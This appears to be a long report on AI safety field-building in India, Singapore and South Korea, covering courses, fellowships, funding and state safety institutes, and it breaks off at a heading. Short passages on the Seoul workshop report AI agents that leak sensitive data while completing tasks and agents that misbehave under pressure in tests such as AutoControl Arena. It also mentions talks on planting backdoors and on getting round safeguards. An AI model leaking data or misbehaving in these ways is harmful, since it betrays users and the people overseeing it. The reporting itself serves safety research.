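The programme mixed AI safety with meditation, yoga and hiking. Participants built a timer to stop people talking too long, and a game in which players respond to AI-generated misinformation during an election. In one workshop they made forecasts and scored them with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so confident forecasts that turn out wrong are penalised heavily.

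Most participants were less worried about a single superintelligent system than about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose economic and political influence as AI takes over more work. They compared this to the way small cultures are already losing their customs to English, the internet and fast food.

The two organisers reported that beginners and experts held each other back, sessions ran late, and they were too busy with logistics to take part fully. They had assumed that flexibility could replace planning. They concluded that they should set prerequisites or run parallel sessions, pay helpers, and test smaller events in Bangalore before another retreat. Some of the activity continued after the week ended, and by early 2026 Bangalore had AI safety reading groups and shared working space.

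### Why not just send people to BlueDot?

People who propose a local course are often asked, sometimes by grantmakers, why it is needed when a free course with expert facilitators already exists. A weaker copy in Agartala or Chennai may seem a waste of effort.

Supporters of local courses reply that BlueDot misses good people, as its own staff admit. A local course gives applicants BlueDot rejected another chance. It also used to help people who had missed a deadline, because BlueDot's longer courses started only about every three months. That matters less now that BlueDot runs frequent intensive courses.

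They also value the management experience that organisers gain from running a course, which is hard to get elsewhere because jobs at established organisations are scarce. A good organiser can then introduce newcomers to one another and advise them about local employers. Some groups grow into something larger. A French student group produced the ML4Good training camps and the organisation behind the AI Safety Atlas, and BlueDot grew out of an effective altruism group in Cambridge. But these examples were picked because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the groups that closed without producing anything.

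One researcher argued that there is no particular reason to teach AI safety locally because, apart from governance, it isn't a local problem. The premise is sound, but people benefit from having a mathematics teacher in their town even though mathematics isn't a local problem either. The argument is a stronger objection to a local research agenda than to a local class.

Cost is harder to settle. One commenter proposed comparing courses by

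value per dollar = (quality of later research × years by which the course brings it forward) / cost per participant

If a local course cost twice as much per person and its graduates' research were half as good, it would have to speed up their careers four times as much to match BlueDot. The commenter guessed that BlueDot had both the stronger participants and the lower costs. But volunteer-run courses can cost very little, as AI Safety Collab showed. BlueDot has raised $71 million, or roughly $7,100 for each person trained, though that isn't its cost per participant because the money also pays for grants and future work. A leading supporter of local courses doubted that anyone had compared the two rigorously.

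The choice also depends on what happens to people BlueDot turns down. Suppose 100 people in Bangalore apply to its alignment course and it accepts 28, matching its acceptance rate in March 2025. Suppose also that a local course would give each person BlueDot accepts one unit of benefit, and BlueDot's course would give them two. The table shows the total benefit under two assumptions about the other 72.

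| Choice | The 72 benefit as much as the 28 | The 72 benefit a third as much |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on BlueDot alone | 56 | 56 |
| Teach all 100 locally | 100 | 52 |
| Send 28 to BlueDot and teach 72 locally | 128 | 80 |

Using both courses gives the best result in each case, before counting costs. How much it helps depends on how good the rejected applicants are, which BlueDot could investigate by following up a larger sample of them. Most supporters of local courses would accept this division of labour. Even the case against relying on BlueDot includes the view that most newcomers should go there unless a nearby group can serve them properly.

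Dewi Erwan, who leads BlueDot, agreed with much of the case for local courses. He thought people were wrong to avoid a project because someone else was already doing it, and said a rival would push BlueDot to improve, as Adidas and Puma had pushed each other. BlueDot had a team of six at the time. Its course material is free, which supports his claim that he welcomes competitors, though a group that copies the material will find it hard to become a serious rival.

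The researcher who questioned local courses also thought that the field mainly lacked money, rather than mentors and managers. A supporter conceded that this might be true, since new groups could get a small first grant but struggled to raise more than $100,000. Erwan takes the opposite view in a 2026 interview on BlueDot Impact's blog, whose title includes "why talent is the bottleneck". Both views could be right in different places. An employer in San Francisco may struggle to find experienced researchers while a capable graduate in Hyderabad can't find anyone to pay for research there. If so, another introductory course in India would leave more people waiting for paid work.

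The argument for local courses fits the IIT Delhi reading groups and the Ooty retreat better than it fits AI Safety India's course. The reading groups and the retreat brought together people who could keep meeting. The course was online and open to the world, so it competed with BlueDot where BlueDot is strongest. The best reasons for running it were the longer coding practice, the extra places and the fellowship that was supposed to follow.

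### An Indian centre with its own base

The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, a public university in Chennai, didn't grow out of a Western course. Its head, Balaraman Ravindran, also led the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines and chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI at the 2026 summit.

The university employs CeRAI's professors, and Google announced a $1 million grant towards setting up the centre in 2022. Other parts of Ravindran's department are named after private backers, such as Bosch. CeRAI therefore has some Western funding, but its professors would keep their posts if a foreign grant ended, which is security that no volunteer group in India has.

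The Indian government also funds this kind of work. A December 2024 call for projects on safe and trusted AI drew more than 400 proposals, of which the government chose five, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*. In May 2025, IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, invited organisations to become partners in its new safety institute and encouraged joint applications (IndiaAI, 2025). A volunteer group would probably have its best chance as a university's partner.

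State support can also fail to cover research. Ravindran's working group proposed a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tests and advice for countries with few resources. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), he told Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India that the Commons hadn't received enough money for development work and would begin as a repository of what others had made.

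CeRAI's researchers seem to choose many of their own questions. The projects in CeRAI's *Safe AI* include one on whether language models are accurate and fair enough for Indian legal work and another on keeping people involved when AI systems learn by trial and error. Ravindran told Singh that he would put the next dollar into governance, ahead of alignment or interpretability. He wants more attention to people's emotional dependence on AI, and he called "existential risk" one of the field's most overused terms. He thinks discussions in poorer countries shouldn't begin with a remote chance of extinction when AI could improve health care and schools there.

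Outsiders take part in CeRAI's discussions. The programme for its pre-summit meeting, *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, listed speakers from the Japanese government, Microsoft and Anthropic alongside Indian academics, with an Indian official as moderator. Speaking there gives a company a chance to persuade people, but it isn't evidence that the company sets the research agenda.

CeRAI does better than the volunteer groups on four of the five signs of local independence: research questions, mentors, paid posts and sources of money. A Western funder might still hesitate, because much of the centre's work is about fairness and trust rather than loss of control over advanced AI. Local independence is bound to produce such disagreements about priorities, and a funder who wants Indian researchers to choose their own questions has to accept them.

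The centre also has access to far more students than any safety group. Ravindran was one of the three teachers of Responsible & Safe AI Systems, which 11,880 people joined in 2024, almost five times BlueDot's worldwide enrolment that year. Joining took little commitment, and some students wanted the three university credits, so the 5,114 who registered for the exam are a better measure of serious interest. Kumaraguru and colleagues don't report how many passed. The course's students didn't get the small discussion groups or introductions to employers that BlueDot offers.

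There is little evidence that graduates of BlueDot or AI Safety India go on to work at CeRAI. The closest link is an undated online event, AI Safety Community Events' *AI Safety Meet-Up India*, where a briefing on BlueDot came before a talk by Vibhav Mittal, a lawyer and CeRAI fellow. AI Safety India's planned meetups at IIT Madras might have created another link. Both would have let newcomers meet people from the university, but neither shows that anyone got a job at CeRAI. The centre could find out by asking applicants for its research jobs which courses they had taken.

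## The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship

AI Safety India set no date for its planned research fellowship, but the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), a nonprofit that launched in early 2025, began its first fellowship on 21 September 2026. Until it ends on 4 December, fellows live in Singapore, work full-time and meet an experienced researcher every week. Their subjects include technical safety, loss of control and the governance of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Each project should produce a research paper, a policy brief or a blog post.

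### What SASH took from MATS

Ryan Kidd, the MATS co-director who paid for TARA's first round, advises the fellowship, according to *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*, a listing on the student website HeySuccess. That probably explains why the fellowship has so much in common with TARA.

| | MATS, summer 2026 | SASH, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Place | Berkeley, London or remote | Singapore, in person only |
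| Stipend | $15,000 | S$5,000 a month, or about $3,900 |
| Computing | $12,000 per fellow | Up to $30,000 per project |
| Housing and travel | Included | Included |
| Meals | Included | Not listed |

SASH pays fellows 14% to 28% less per week than MATS. It advertises a three-month programme, but the dates span only 11 weeks, so a fellow would receive about $11,800 if paid for three full months or $9,900 if paid for 11 weeks. The computing budget is harder to compare because fellows may share a project. Two people sharing one would have up to $15,000 each, more than at MATS, but three would have only up to $10,000 each. SASH also employs research managers, who help fellows solve problems with their projects and plan their next job.

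The mix of mentors is new. Some come from Western organisations, including the University of Oxford, FAR.AI and the company Lucid Computing. Others come from Tsinghua and Fudan, two leading Chinese universities, and from Concordia AI, a safety organisation with offices in Beijing and Singapore. The National University of Singapore (NUS) is the only Singaporean institution represented. SASH wants fellows to form relationships that will help Chinese and Western researchers cooperate later, so it asked for applicants who were good at technical research and comfortable working across cultures.

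A mentor at Fudan could help a fellow who wants to compare how Chinese and American developers test whether a model will help with a cyberattack. The mentor could point out Chinese tests that nobody has described in English and introduce the fellow to the people who run them, which few mentors in Berkeley could do. SASH promises weekly meetings but doesn't say that the mentors will be in Singapore. If the Fudan mentor joins by video from Shanghai, the fellow could have the same conversation from anywhere. The benefit of being in Singapore would then come mostly from the other fellows and from visitors to SASH's office in Chinatown.

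### From shared desks to an international organisation

Miro Plueckebaum, SASH's founder, led product work in Singapore and Beijing for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. He later worked at Conjecture, the London company that co-hosted Japan's first alignment conference. In April 2025 he was dividing his time between SASH and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to his conference biography, SCAI's *Miro Plueckebaum* (2025).

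SASH began as a shared office and events space, and 112 people went to its launch party. According to SASH's invitation, five members gave short talks there about their work. At least four represented foreign organisations, such as FAR.AI and Truthful AI, so the office seems to have served people who lived in Singapore but worked remotely for employers abroad. It also gave newcomers somewhere to meet. SASH and BlueDot Impact held a gathering for course graduates and curious beginners, advertised as *AI Safety Meet-Up Singapore*.

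In 2025 SASH advertised for an executive director in Singapore. The advertisement, *Executive Director*, mentions plans for a residency for leading safety researchers and for bringing existing training programmes to the city. The fellowship is closer to the residency, but is for researchers earlier in their careers.

SASH grew from 1.2 full-time-equivalent staff in December 2025 to ten in September 2026, and it expected to reach 20 within a few months, according to another job advertisement, SASH's *Head of Operations* (2026). Plueckebaum is now managing director and lives mainly in London, where SASH is considering an office. SASH is also registering a British charity, Seabridge AI, and preparing a new name for a more global organisation. The head of operations may work remotely. SASH is looking for a permanent office in Singapore for up to 40 people, and its director of programmes, Vivian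 Leung, lives there.

The $336,000 from Jaan Tallinn's 2025 grant round can't have paid for all this. SASH expects to pay its head of operations $125,000 to $175,000 or more, so the grant wouldn't cover three such salaries for a year. SASH must have raised much more since, but its advertisement doesn't name its donors. In the same round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for MATS, $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and a larger amount for FAR.AI. Tallinn has therefore supported SASH, its adviser's organisation, its founder's other employer at the time and one of the organisations that supply its mentors. If he stopped funding this kind of work, SASH and several of its partners could lose money at the same time.

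### Who are the fellows?

As of early October 2026, the fellowship is in its third week, so it is too early to know what the fellows will produce or where they will work afterwards. SASH does not appear to have published the number of fellows, their names or their countries, so it is unclear how many are from Singapore or elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

SASH says that its programmes attract up to 6,000 applicants per cohort and that alumni now work in governments, leading AI companies and safety organisations. Nobody has completed the fellowship yet, so those alumni must have come from earlier programmes. The 6,000 figure is for SASH's most popular cohort, which may not be a fellowship cohort, and it does not show where the applicants live.

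SASH advertised the fellowship internationally, including on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, and the published criteria give no preference to people from the region. Someone living in Singapore would not need a flight, or perhaps housing, but might have to leave a job for 11 weeks. TARA's Saturday course in the city is a better fit for people with jobs there.

A similar three-month fellowship in Cape Town gives some idea of what to expect. AI Safety South Africa ran it for ten people, with mentors from Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto and MIT. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists eight countries the fellows came from, including China, India and Singapore. If at least one fellow came from each country, no more than three were South African, so a local organisation ran the fellowship mostly for visitors,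 which may have been its intention. SASH could publish the number of its fellows and their countries without naming anyone.

### Where Chinese and Western researchers meet

Singapore's leaders want the city to be a place where people from rival countries can talk. In its updated national AI strategy, the Singapore government (2026) aims to strengthen its position as a "trusted hub for open exchange". Damazo-Santos (2025) described Singapore as a neutral hub for safety work in *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table*.

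The clearest evidence is the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from government-organised meetings in 2025 and 2026. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first edition, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The second also had more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries. Singapore AISI lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and Ant Group. Few other AI safety documents have probably involved all six companies.

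Of the 14 people on the 2026 steering committee, six worked for North American organisations, five for Chinese ones (counting Concordia AI) and three for Singaporean ones. None came from an institution in Japan, South Korea, India or the rest of Southeast Asia, but the wider group included two people from South Korea's state safety institute, one from Japan's and an official from India's IT ministry.

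Singaporeans did more of the organising than the writing. The three lead writers worked at Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, while four of the seven people in the secretariat worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's regulator for digital industries. As host, Singapore still had some influence because it helped decide whom to invite and what to discuss. In 2026 the organisers added a second report on managing the risks of AI agents, a subject that fellows at SASH can now study.

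Four contributors to the 2026 document came from SASH or its evaluation team. After the first edition, SASH held a workshop with Concordia AI and Safe AI Forum on what the experts had missed, as described in their *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*. IMDA supported the event.

Fellows leaving may not matter to an organisation with this purpose. If a fellow from Beijing and one from Boston write a paper together and still trust each other five years later, SASH will have achieved its aim, even if neither returns to Singapore. But that outcome would do almost nothing for Singapore by the five signs of local independence. A funder should decide which result it wants before judging the fellowship by where its alumni live.

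### Signs of a research centre

Permanent staff can do far more research in Singapore than visiting fellows. If SASH had 12 fellows, they would work 132 weeks in total, or about two and a half years of one person's time. The 20 staff that SASH expects to have would work eight times as much in a year, although many organise events or run programmes, and some live elsewhere.

The most promising case is Neo Research, which *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests* describes as an independent research and evaluation group in Singapore. SASH launched it and plans to turn it into a separate company. SASH says that Neo Research is Asia's first independent evaluator of frontier AI, and that SASH has published the first comprehensive independent safety evaluations of a leading Chinese model. Clement Neo, who now leads the group, spoke at SASH's launch party on behalf of Apart Research, which runs AI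 safety hackathons. He has moved from representing an outside organisation to running one in Singapore, and a local hub should help more people do the same.

SASH has also built a portable device to demonstrate inference verification, which means checking what the computers running a trained AI model are really doing. Such checks could help rival countries confirm that each is keeping an agreement about AI. SASH has shown the device to officials and AI company employees from the United States, China, Europe and Singapore. Being a meeting place helps this research because engineers need to find out what inspectors on both sides would accept.

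FAR.AI's new office also works on questions that matter to Singapore's government. IMDA and FAR.AI are testing how well chatbots persuade people, because officials worry about the chatbots' effect on vulnerable users. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency worked with FAR.AI on a paper about securing AI agents. These details come from the press release *FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*, which doesn't state who paid for the work or who proposed it, so the office's independence is still unclear.

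People can also work on Singaporean questions from outside the country. *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*, from the British programme ERA, lists Aditya Mehta, who was designing a way to identify AI agents for use in Singapore. Counting papers about Singapore would therefore overstate how much research takes place there.

So far, the fellowship looks more like a meeting place, and Neo Research looks like the beginning of a local centre. That could change if SASH or NUS hires several fellows after December, because the fellowship would then have recruited researchers to Singapore, as MATS recruits them to Berkeley.

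### State money that independent groups can't apply for

The government has much more money for research than SASH's known donor has given. It plans to spend more than S$1 billion on public AI research by 2030, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore to invest US$785mil in public research on AI* (2026). That money is for AI in general, including industrial uses and training. For safety, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which houses the state safety institute, has a S$50 million grant from the National Research Foundation, according to Singapore AISI.

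Academics could also seek money for safety research from AI Singapore, a national programme that the government set up in 2017. Its *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) offered up to S$1.2 million (about $940,000) per proposal for projects of up to three years. The maximum grant was almost three times SASH's grant from Tallinn. Each proposal had to address discrimination, copyright, social resilience or the control of AI agents, and "alignment and safety" was one of three topics under the control of agents. AI Singapore may not have funded any alignment research through the call, since an applicant could have won with a project on copyright.

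The call was meant to unite technical researchers with people from the social sciences and humanities. Technical experts could receive up to S$900,000 of the total and their partners up to S$300,000. Both sums include 30% for the institution's indirect costs, such as buildings and administration. If the university calculates that 30% on the direct costs, about S$923,000 remains for research, or S$308,000 a year. This would pay for two people at the S$120,000 to S$150,000 a year that SASH offered its executive director in 2025, or a larger team of junior researchers.

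Only universities, other higher-education institutions and research institutes in Singapore could apply. This excluded lone researchers and volunteer groups, and almost certainly SASH, a nonprofit that mainly runs programmes and events. They would have to persuade an academic to lead the proposal, perhaps one of the fellowship's mentors at NUS. AI Singapore doesn't specify in the call whether outside organisations may join as partners. It supports start-ups through other schemes, according to The Straits Times' *NTU provost to helm S’pore’s national AI programme from July 1*, so Neo Research may have more options once it is a separate company.

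The call gave academics more freedom than safety researchers have in Japan, where the state institute buys work that officials have specified. Applicants in Singapore had to choose one of four themes but could set their own question within it. They could also plan for up to three years, compared with 11 weeks for a fellow at SASH.

Applications closed in July 2025, and the winning projects were due to start in January 2026, so some could run until the end of 2028. A fellow who wants to stay in Singapore after 4 December might find a job on one of these projects, employed by a university rather than SASH.

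## South Korea: a visiting workshop and the groups around it

FAR.AI held a one-day workshop in Seoul on 6 July 2026, the same month it opened its Singapore office. Nearly 200 people came from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations, according to FAR.AI's account, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). A state institute and several universities in South Korea already employ people to work on AI safety, so what Western money could add is less obvious there than it is for Japan's volunteer groups.

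### A day beside ICML

FAR.AI held the workshop alongside ICML, the machine-learning conference, which was in Seoul that week. Many speakers were probably coming anyway, which keeps travel costs down. FAR.AI may therefore have chosen Seoul because of ICML rather than any activity in Korean AI safety. Earlier workshops in the series took place in San Diego, Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans, San Francisco and London.

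The day consisted of talks and panels, and FAR.AI put recordings on YouTube. Other conversations were off the record unless the participants agreed otherwise, which helps officials and company researchers speak freely. A student in Busan who only watches the recordings, however, misses the introductions to possible mentors and employers.

FAR.AI's event page, also titled *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), lists Kimin Lee of KAIST, a leading Korean science and technology university, and Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai as the two members of the programme committee. So a Korean academic had some influence over the programme. FAR.AI doesn't mention a Korean co-host, but it planned its next workshop, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a local group.

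### One speaker from a Korean institution

FAR.AI names 26 people who spoke or moderated, and the event page adds two more. Only one of the 28, Myuhng-Joo Kim, who heads the Korea AI Safety Institute, worked at a Korean institution. Three worked at Chinese institutions (Alibaba, Fudan and Tsinghua) and none at an institution in Japan, Singapore or India. The count goes by employer, so it would miss a Korean researcher working in California. FAR.AI may also have left some speakers out of both lists.

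Kim spoke on a panel about national approaches to AI safety rather than giving a talk, so none of the talks FAR.AI describes came from a Korean institution. He explained that Korean law defines safety as protecting citizens from AI risks and preserving trust in a society that uses AI. Other countries start from different definitions, but Kim argued that they can cooperate if they share testing methods and produce comparable evidence.

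His example was a six-month study with Singapore of whether AI agents leak data. The two countries used separate testing systems on 12 scenarios, and both found that an agent can complete a task perfectly and still leak sensitive information. If an agent completes its task in 90% of runs and leaks data in 20%, and the two are unrelated, it completes the task without leaking in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of runs and completes it while leaking in 18%. Someone who checked only for completed tasks would count that 18% as successes.

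Kim also wanted countries to agree on when a safety evaluation should be compulsory. Governments often use a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Training compute is easy to measure, but a small specialised model can do serious harm, and an ordinary model becomes riskier when someone gives it new tools. If a hospital lets a small model read patient records and send emails, the model's training compute stays the same, so a compute threshold doesn't trigger a new evaluation.

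Kim proposed combining compute with the model's demonstrated capabilities, its autonomy, how many people use it, which tools it can access and how sensitive its field is. This would cover the hospital's model. But developers could dispute most of these criteria, and countries would have to agree on how to weight each one.

Some of the foreign talks were directly useful to Kim's institute, which tests Korean models. Noam Brown of OpenAI described a cybersecurity test on which GPT-5.5 scored 82% and its predecessor 79%. The gap looked small because the older model had spent longer thinking before it answered. Brown recommended testing models at several levels of computing power and extrapolating from the results, since a model that seems harmless when tested with little computing power may be dangerous when it is given more to think for longer.

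Changyi Li of Fudan presented AutoControl Arena, which automatically creates situations that might tempt an agent to misbehave. It uses ordinary code for the parts that must work reliably and a language model to write the scenario. Models that looked safe in normal conditions often failed under pressure, and stronger models sometimes failed worse. A Korean tester could learn of both methods in an afternoon, but a beginner would need help with the first experiment the following week.

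FAR.AI also held its earlier Singapore workshop, on 23 April 2025, the day before a large machine-learning conference. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports over 150 researchers and more than 40 presentations, including 20 five-minute talks, one of which covered the Singapore state institute's experience of testing AI applications. Short talks make it easier to include little-known local researchers, and FAR.AI could have held more of these talks in Seoul to present work from Korean universities.

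### Who paid?

FAR.AI doesn't name a sponsor for the Seoul workshop. The most likely source is two grants that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended for FAR.Futures, FAR.AI's events and outreach programme. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024) describes the first grant, and Good Ventures confirms the second.

| Award date | Amount over two years | Average per year |
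|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $1,800,000 | $900,000 |
| April 2025 | $6,650,000 | $3,325,000 |

If each grant began when the funder awarded it, the first had run out by July 2026 and the second will last until April 2027. The second grant also pays for staff and running costs, and neither is specific to Asia. FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a two-day event in March for more than 200 people, and in 2025 FAR.AI held an AI policy conference in Washington. Without accounts for each event, outsiders can't tell how much FAR.AI spent in Seoul.

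Other donors may have contributed. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, along with Coefficient, among FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025. If the April 2025 grant is part of that $30 million, it makes up less than a quarter of the total.

Open Philanthropy has also recommended two grants for longer support. One was $1.7 million over three years for FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley that is open all year. The other was $77,000, about 1% of FAR.AI's 2025 events grant, to AI Safety Argentina for a six-month scholarship programme at the University of Buenos Aires. The Argentine grant may be the better model for Seoul, because it supported a local group that worked through a university.

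### What happens between visits

In May 2026, *In-person AI safety communities*, an international directory from Alignment Ecosystem Development, listed groups in Japan, Singapore, India, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Vietnam but none in South Korea. The group at National Taiwan University runs reading groups and intensive workshops based on the ARENA curriculum. A Korean university could do the same without a visiting organisation.

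The directory's lack of a Korean group is weak evidence that none exists, because it also leaves out Tokyo's Shiba AI Lab and seems to list one Indian university's group twice. A few web searches in Korean and English found no student group or course cohort in South Korea devoted to AI safety, but they could easily have missed a group that organises in private chats. The searches also found no Western grant to such a group, but they didn't cover funders' databases. Effective Altruism South Korea has been eligible for small expense grants from the movement's central organisation, but that doesn't show it received any.

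Korean students have organised some activities themselves. In spring 2024, a doctoral student at KAIST ran a series of five talks, some online and some hybrid, and invited others to help organise more. The subjects included removing unwanted behaviour from models and planting backdoors in their training data. The student chose all five speakers, who worked abroad at places such as Oxford, IBM and ETH Zurich. That spring, a Korean-language study group also met in the evening to discuss trustworthy AI and ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

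Universities offer more regular teaching. In December 2025, KAIST held a series of public tutorials, including one on mechanistic interpretability. One lecturer, who now directs KAIST's centre for explainable AI, earned a doctorate in Illinois and worked at a laboratory in Berkeley before returning to Korea in 2013. His career shows that someone can train in the Bay Area and return home to mentor others if a university there offers a permanent job.

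KAIST's researchers also work on problems that Western safety groups would recognise. In 2025, the KAIST AIPR Lab published a training method meant to make language models put safety first when they receive harmful instructions. *Professor Changick Kim's Team Develops Key Technology to Make Personalized AI Safer*, from KAIST, describes a way to keep a model safe when customers retrain it on their own data, without needing extra safety data. The lead author of that work was a doctoral student. These laboratories provide mentors and research experience mainly to people they admit or employ.

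Other Korean discussions of AI have a wider scope. SNU Center for Trustworthy AI's *Erewhon* (2023) advertised a reading group at Seoul National University that met every two weeks to discuss AI, law and the humanities. The Asia Business Daily's *"AI into Civil Society" Founding of Gasulyeon AI Future Forum* reports that a civic science association started a forum in 2024 with 16 co-chairs, including a lawyer, company heads and professors. The Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, held a workshop in Seoul in November 2025. Choi's *Shaping AI* lists the head of a Korean digital-rights group and a doctoral student among the speakers.

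The Goethe-Institut's workshop provided Western support for discussion among Koreans, although it was about ethics and power rather than loss of control. Organisers in Tokyo and Singapore are trying to build a route for newcomers from a first course to a research project, but none of these activities clearly offers one. Someone at KAIST may not need such a route, but an engineer in Daegu who can't return to university might.

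### The Korea AI Safety Institute

The state institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government research body, and is based in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Kim, an information security professor, became its first director. At the opening, he said its job was to help Korean companies reduce risks that could hurt their competitiveness, not to regulate them (The Korea Times, 2025).

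On the Seoul panel, Stephen Casper, an American researcher, contrasted the European Union's AI Office, which can fine companies, with the British institute, which tests their models by invitation. As Kim describes it, the Korean institute is closer to the British one. The Korean institute began with a consortium of 24 members, including the technology companies Naver, KT and Kakao as well as Seoul National University, KAIST and Korea University. The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* notes that the heads of AI centres at KAIST and Seoul National University attended the opening.

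The institute divides its research between present risks, such as bias, explainability, cyberattacks and deepfakes, and future risks. Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Research* places alignment in the second group, along with protective measures for more advanced AI. A Korean researcher who wants to study alignment therefore has a possible employer at home, and Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* directs applicants to ETRI's recruitment page. But listing alignment as a research theme doesn't show how many people work on it.

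In October 2025 Kim also said that leading state institutes were turning away from hypothetical threats from the models themselves and towards malicious uses of AI, according to *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025). Korea's institute expected sharply increased funding in 2026, which it planned to spend on more testing and on partnerships with groups such as the American company Scale AI. Its budget does not seem to be easily available in English, so it is hard to compare with the Japanese institute's.

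Another partner is the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025) describes discussions that began in July 2025 about the Korean institute's AI Risk Map, which sorts risks by their causes, when they arise and who is responsible. In November a Korean delegation went to Washington and proposed joint research on risks to national security. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American foundation, helped pay for IST's wider work with policymakers, so Western philanthropy may support work with the Korean state even when no grant goes to Korea.

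Foreign companies and governments also come to the institute. It will work with Anthropic on Korean-language safety evaluations of models, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity*. This gives Korean testers useful experience, though a developer that helps evaluate its own models has an interest in the results. In May 2026 the British embassy hosted a discussion in Seoul of the International AI Safety Report, which the UK AI Security Institute and a Korean policy institute organised, according to KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026).

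The day after FAR.AI's workshop, the Korean government opened a larger programme. Luma's *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security (SFASS)* (2026) advertised two days of talks and practical training. The science ministry hosted the forum, and ETRI and the safety institute organised it. Their partners included Google, Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks. On the second day, participants could try red-teaming (attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses). People had to apply for a place but didn't need a ticket to ICML. The Korean state was able to organise a conference alongside a visiting Western event, whereas volunteers in Tokyo couldn't keep their annual conference going.

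### Does Korea still need Western donors?

The case for sending the money elsewhere is that Korea already has much of what Japan's volunteers lack. KAIST has mentors and research students, and the institute has paid posts and foreign partners. An American foundation's grant for another doctoral student in an established KAIST laboratory might only replace money the university or the government would have provided. The same grant could make more difference to an unpaid researcher in Tokyo.

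The reply is that neither the government nor the universities necessarily support independent groups. Suppose three engineers in Seoul want to publish an unfavourable safety test of a Naver model. Naver is a founding partner of the state institute, which also wants to help Korean companies compete. A university laboratory might help, but not if it hopes for a contract from Naver. The engineers would need a funder willing to displease the institute or the laboratory.

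Cozmin Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute said on the Seoul panel that governments need both their own technical experts and independent evaluators outside government to judge a company's safety report. Korea has begun to hire such experts, but it is less clear who would pay for the outside evaluators, or for someone to organise a course for people who aren't at a university.

Even government and civil society sometimes overlap. Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Leadership* lists Kim as both director of the institute and president of the International Association of Artificial Intelligence and Ethics. This may help the association influence policy, but would make it awkward for the association to criticise the institute.

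The reply makes a convincing case for funding independent testing and open courses, but a weaker one for funding Korean research in general. It also lacks direct evidence, because no public record shows how many independent Korean groups have asked the government or Western donors for money and failed to get it. There may be few applicants because the kind of people who would volunteer in Tokyo can find research posts in Korea.

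A donor could find out by paying one organiser in Seoul for a year. If that cost about $60,000, Koskinen's figure for an employee in Japan, it would be less than 2% of what FAR.AI's second events grant provides each year. The organiser could run an ARENA group in Korean for people outside the universities and help them apply for money for their first projects. If hardly anyone joined, the donor would have a good reason to spend the next grant in another country.

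## Fellowships in the Bay Area and London, and where their Asian alumni go

Someone in Daegu or Hyderabad who can't find a mentor nearby can apply for a fellowship abroad. MATS is based in Berkeley and London, LASR Labs and Pivotal at the LISA office in London, and ERA in Cambridge. Each pays fellows to spend two or three months on a research project with an experienced supervisor.

### Pay and length

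The table compares recent terms from MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, LASR Labs, Pivotal and ERA's *About the Fellowship*.

| | MATS, winter 2027 | LASR Labs, winter 2027 | Pivotal, summer 2026 | ERA, winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Berkeley or London, sometimes remote | London | London | Cambridge |
| Length | 12 weeks | 13 weeks | 9 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Stipend | $19,200 | £15,000 | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | £10,000 |
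| Stipend per week | $1,600 | £1,154 | £667 or £889 | £1,000 |
| Housing | Provided | Paid from the stipend | £2,000 towards it for people from outside London | Not listed |
| Extension | 6 to 12 months | None listed | Up to 6 months | None listed |

MATS pays fellows in its autumn 2026 cohort, which ends on 4 December, $5,000 a month, and says it will pay those who start in January $6,400. The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship pays about $3,900 a month, which is about 39% less than MATS's January rate.

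MATS (2026) reports that about 75% of fellows continue into an extension after the initial 12 weeks, and that extensions account for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. A typical fellow therefore stays for nine to 15 months, which is long enough to settle in a new city.

Fellows can also spend the extension at home if their mentor agrees, though MATS encourages them to work from a hub. The stipend rises to $7,680 a month. A fellow who spent a full year in Japan would receive $92,160, more than twice the $40,000 that Koskinen gives for average mid-career pay there. None of Japan's volunteer groups pays close to that much. But the mentor and the funder would still be abroad, and the income would stop after a year.

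### Getting in

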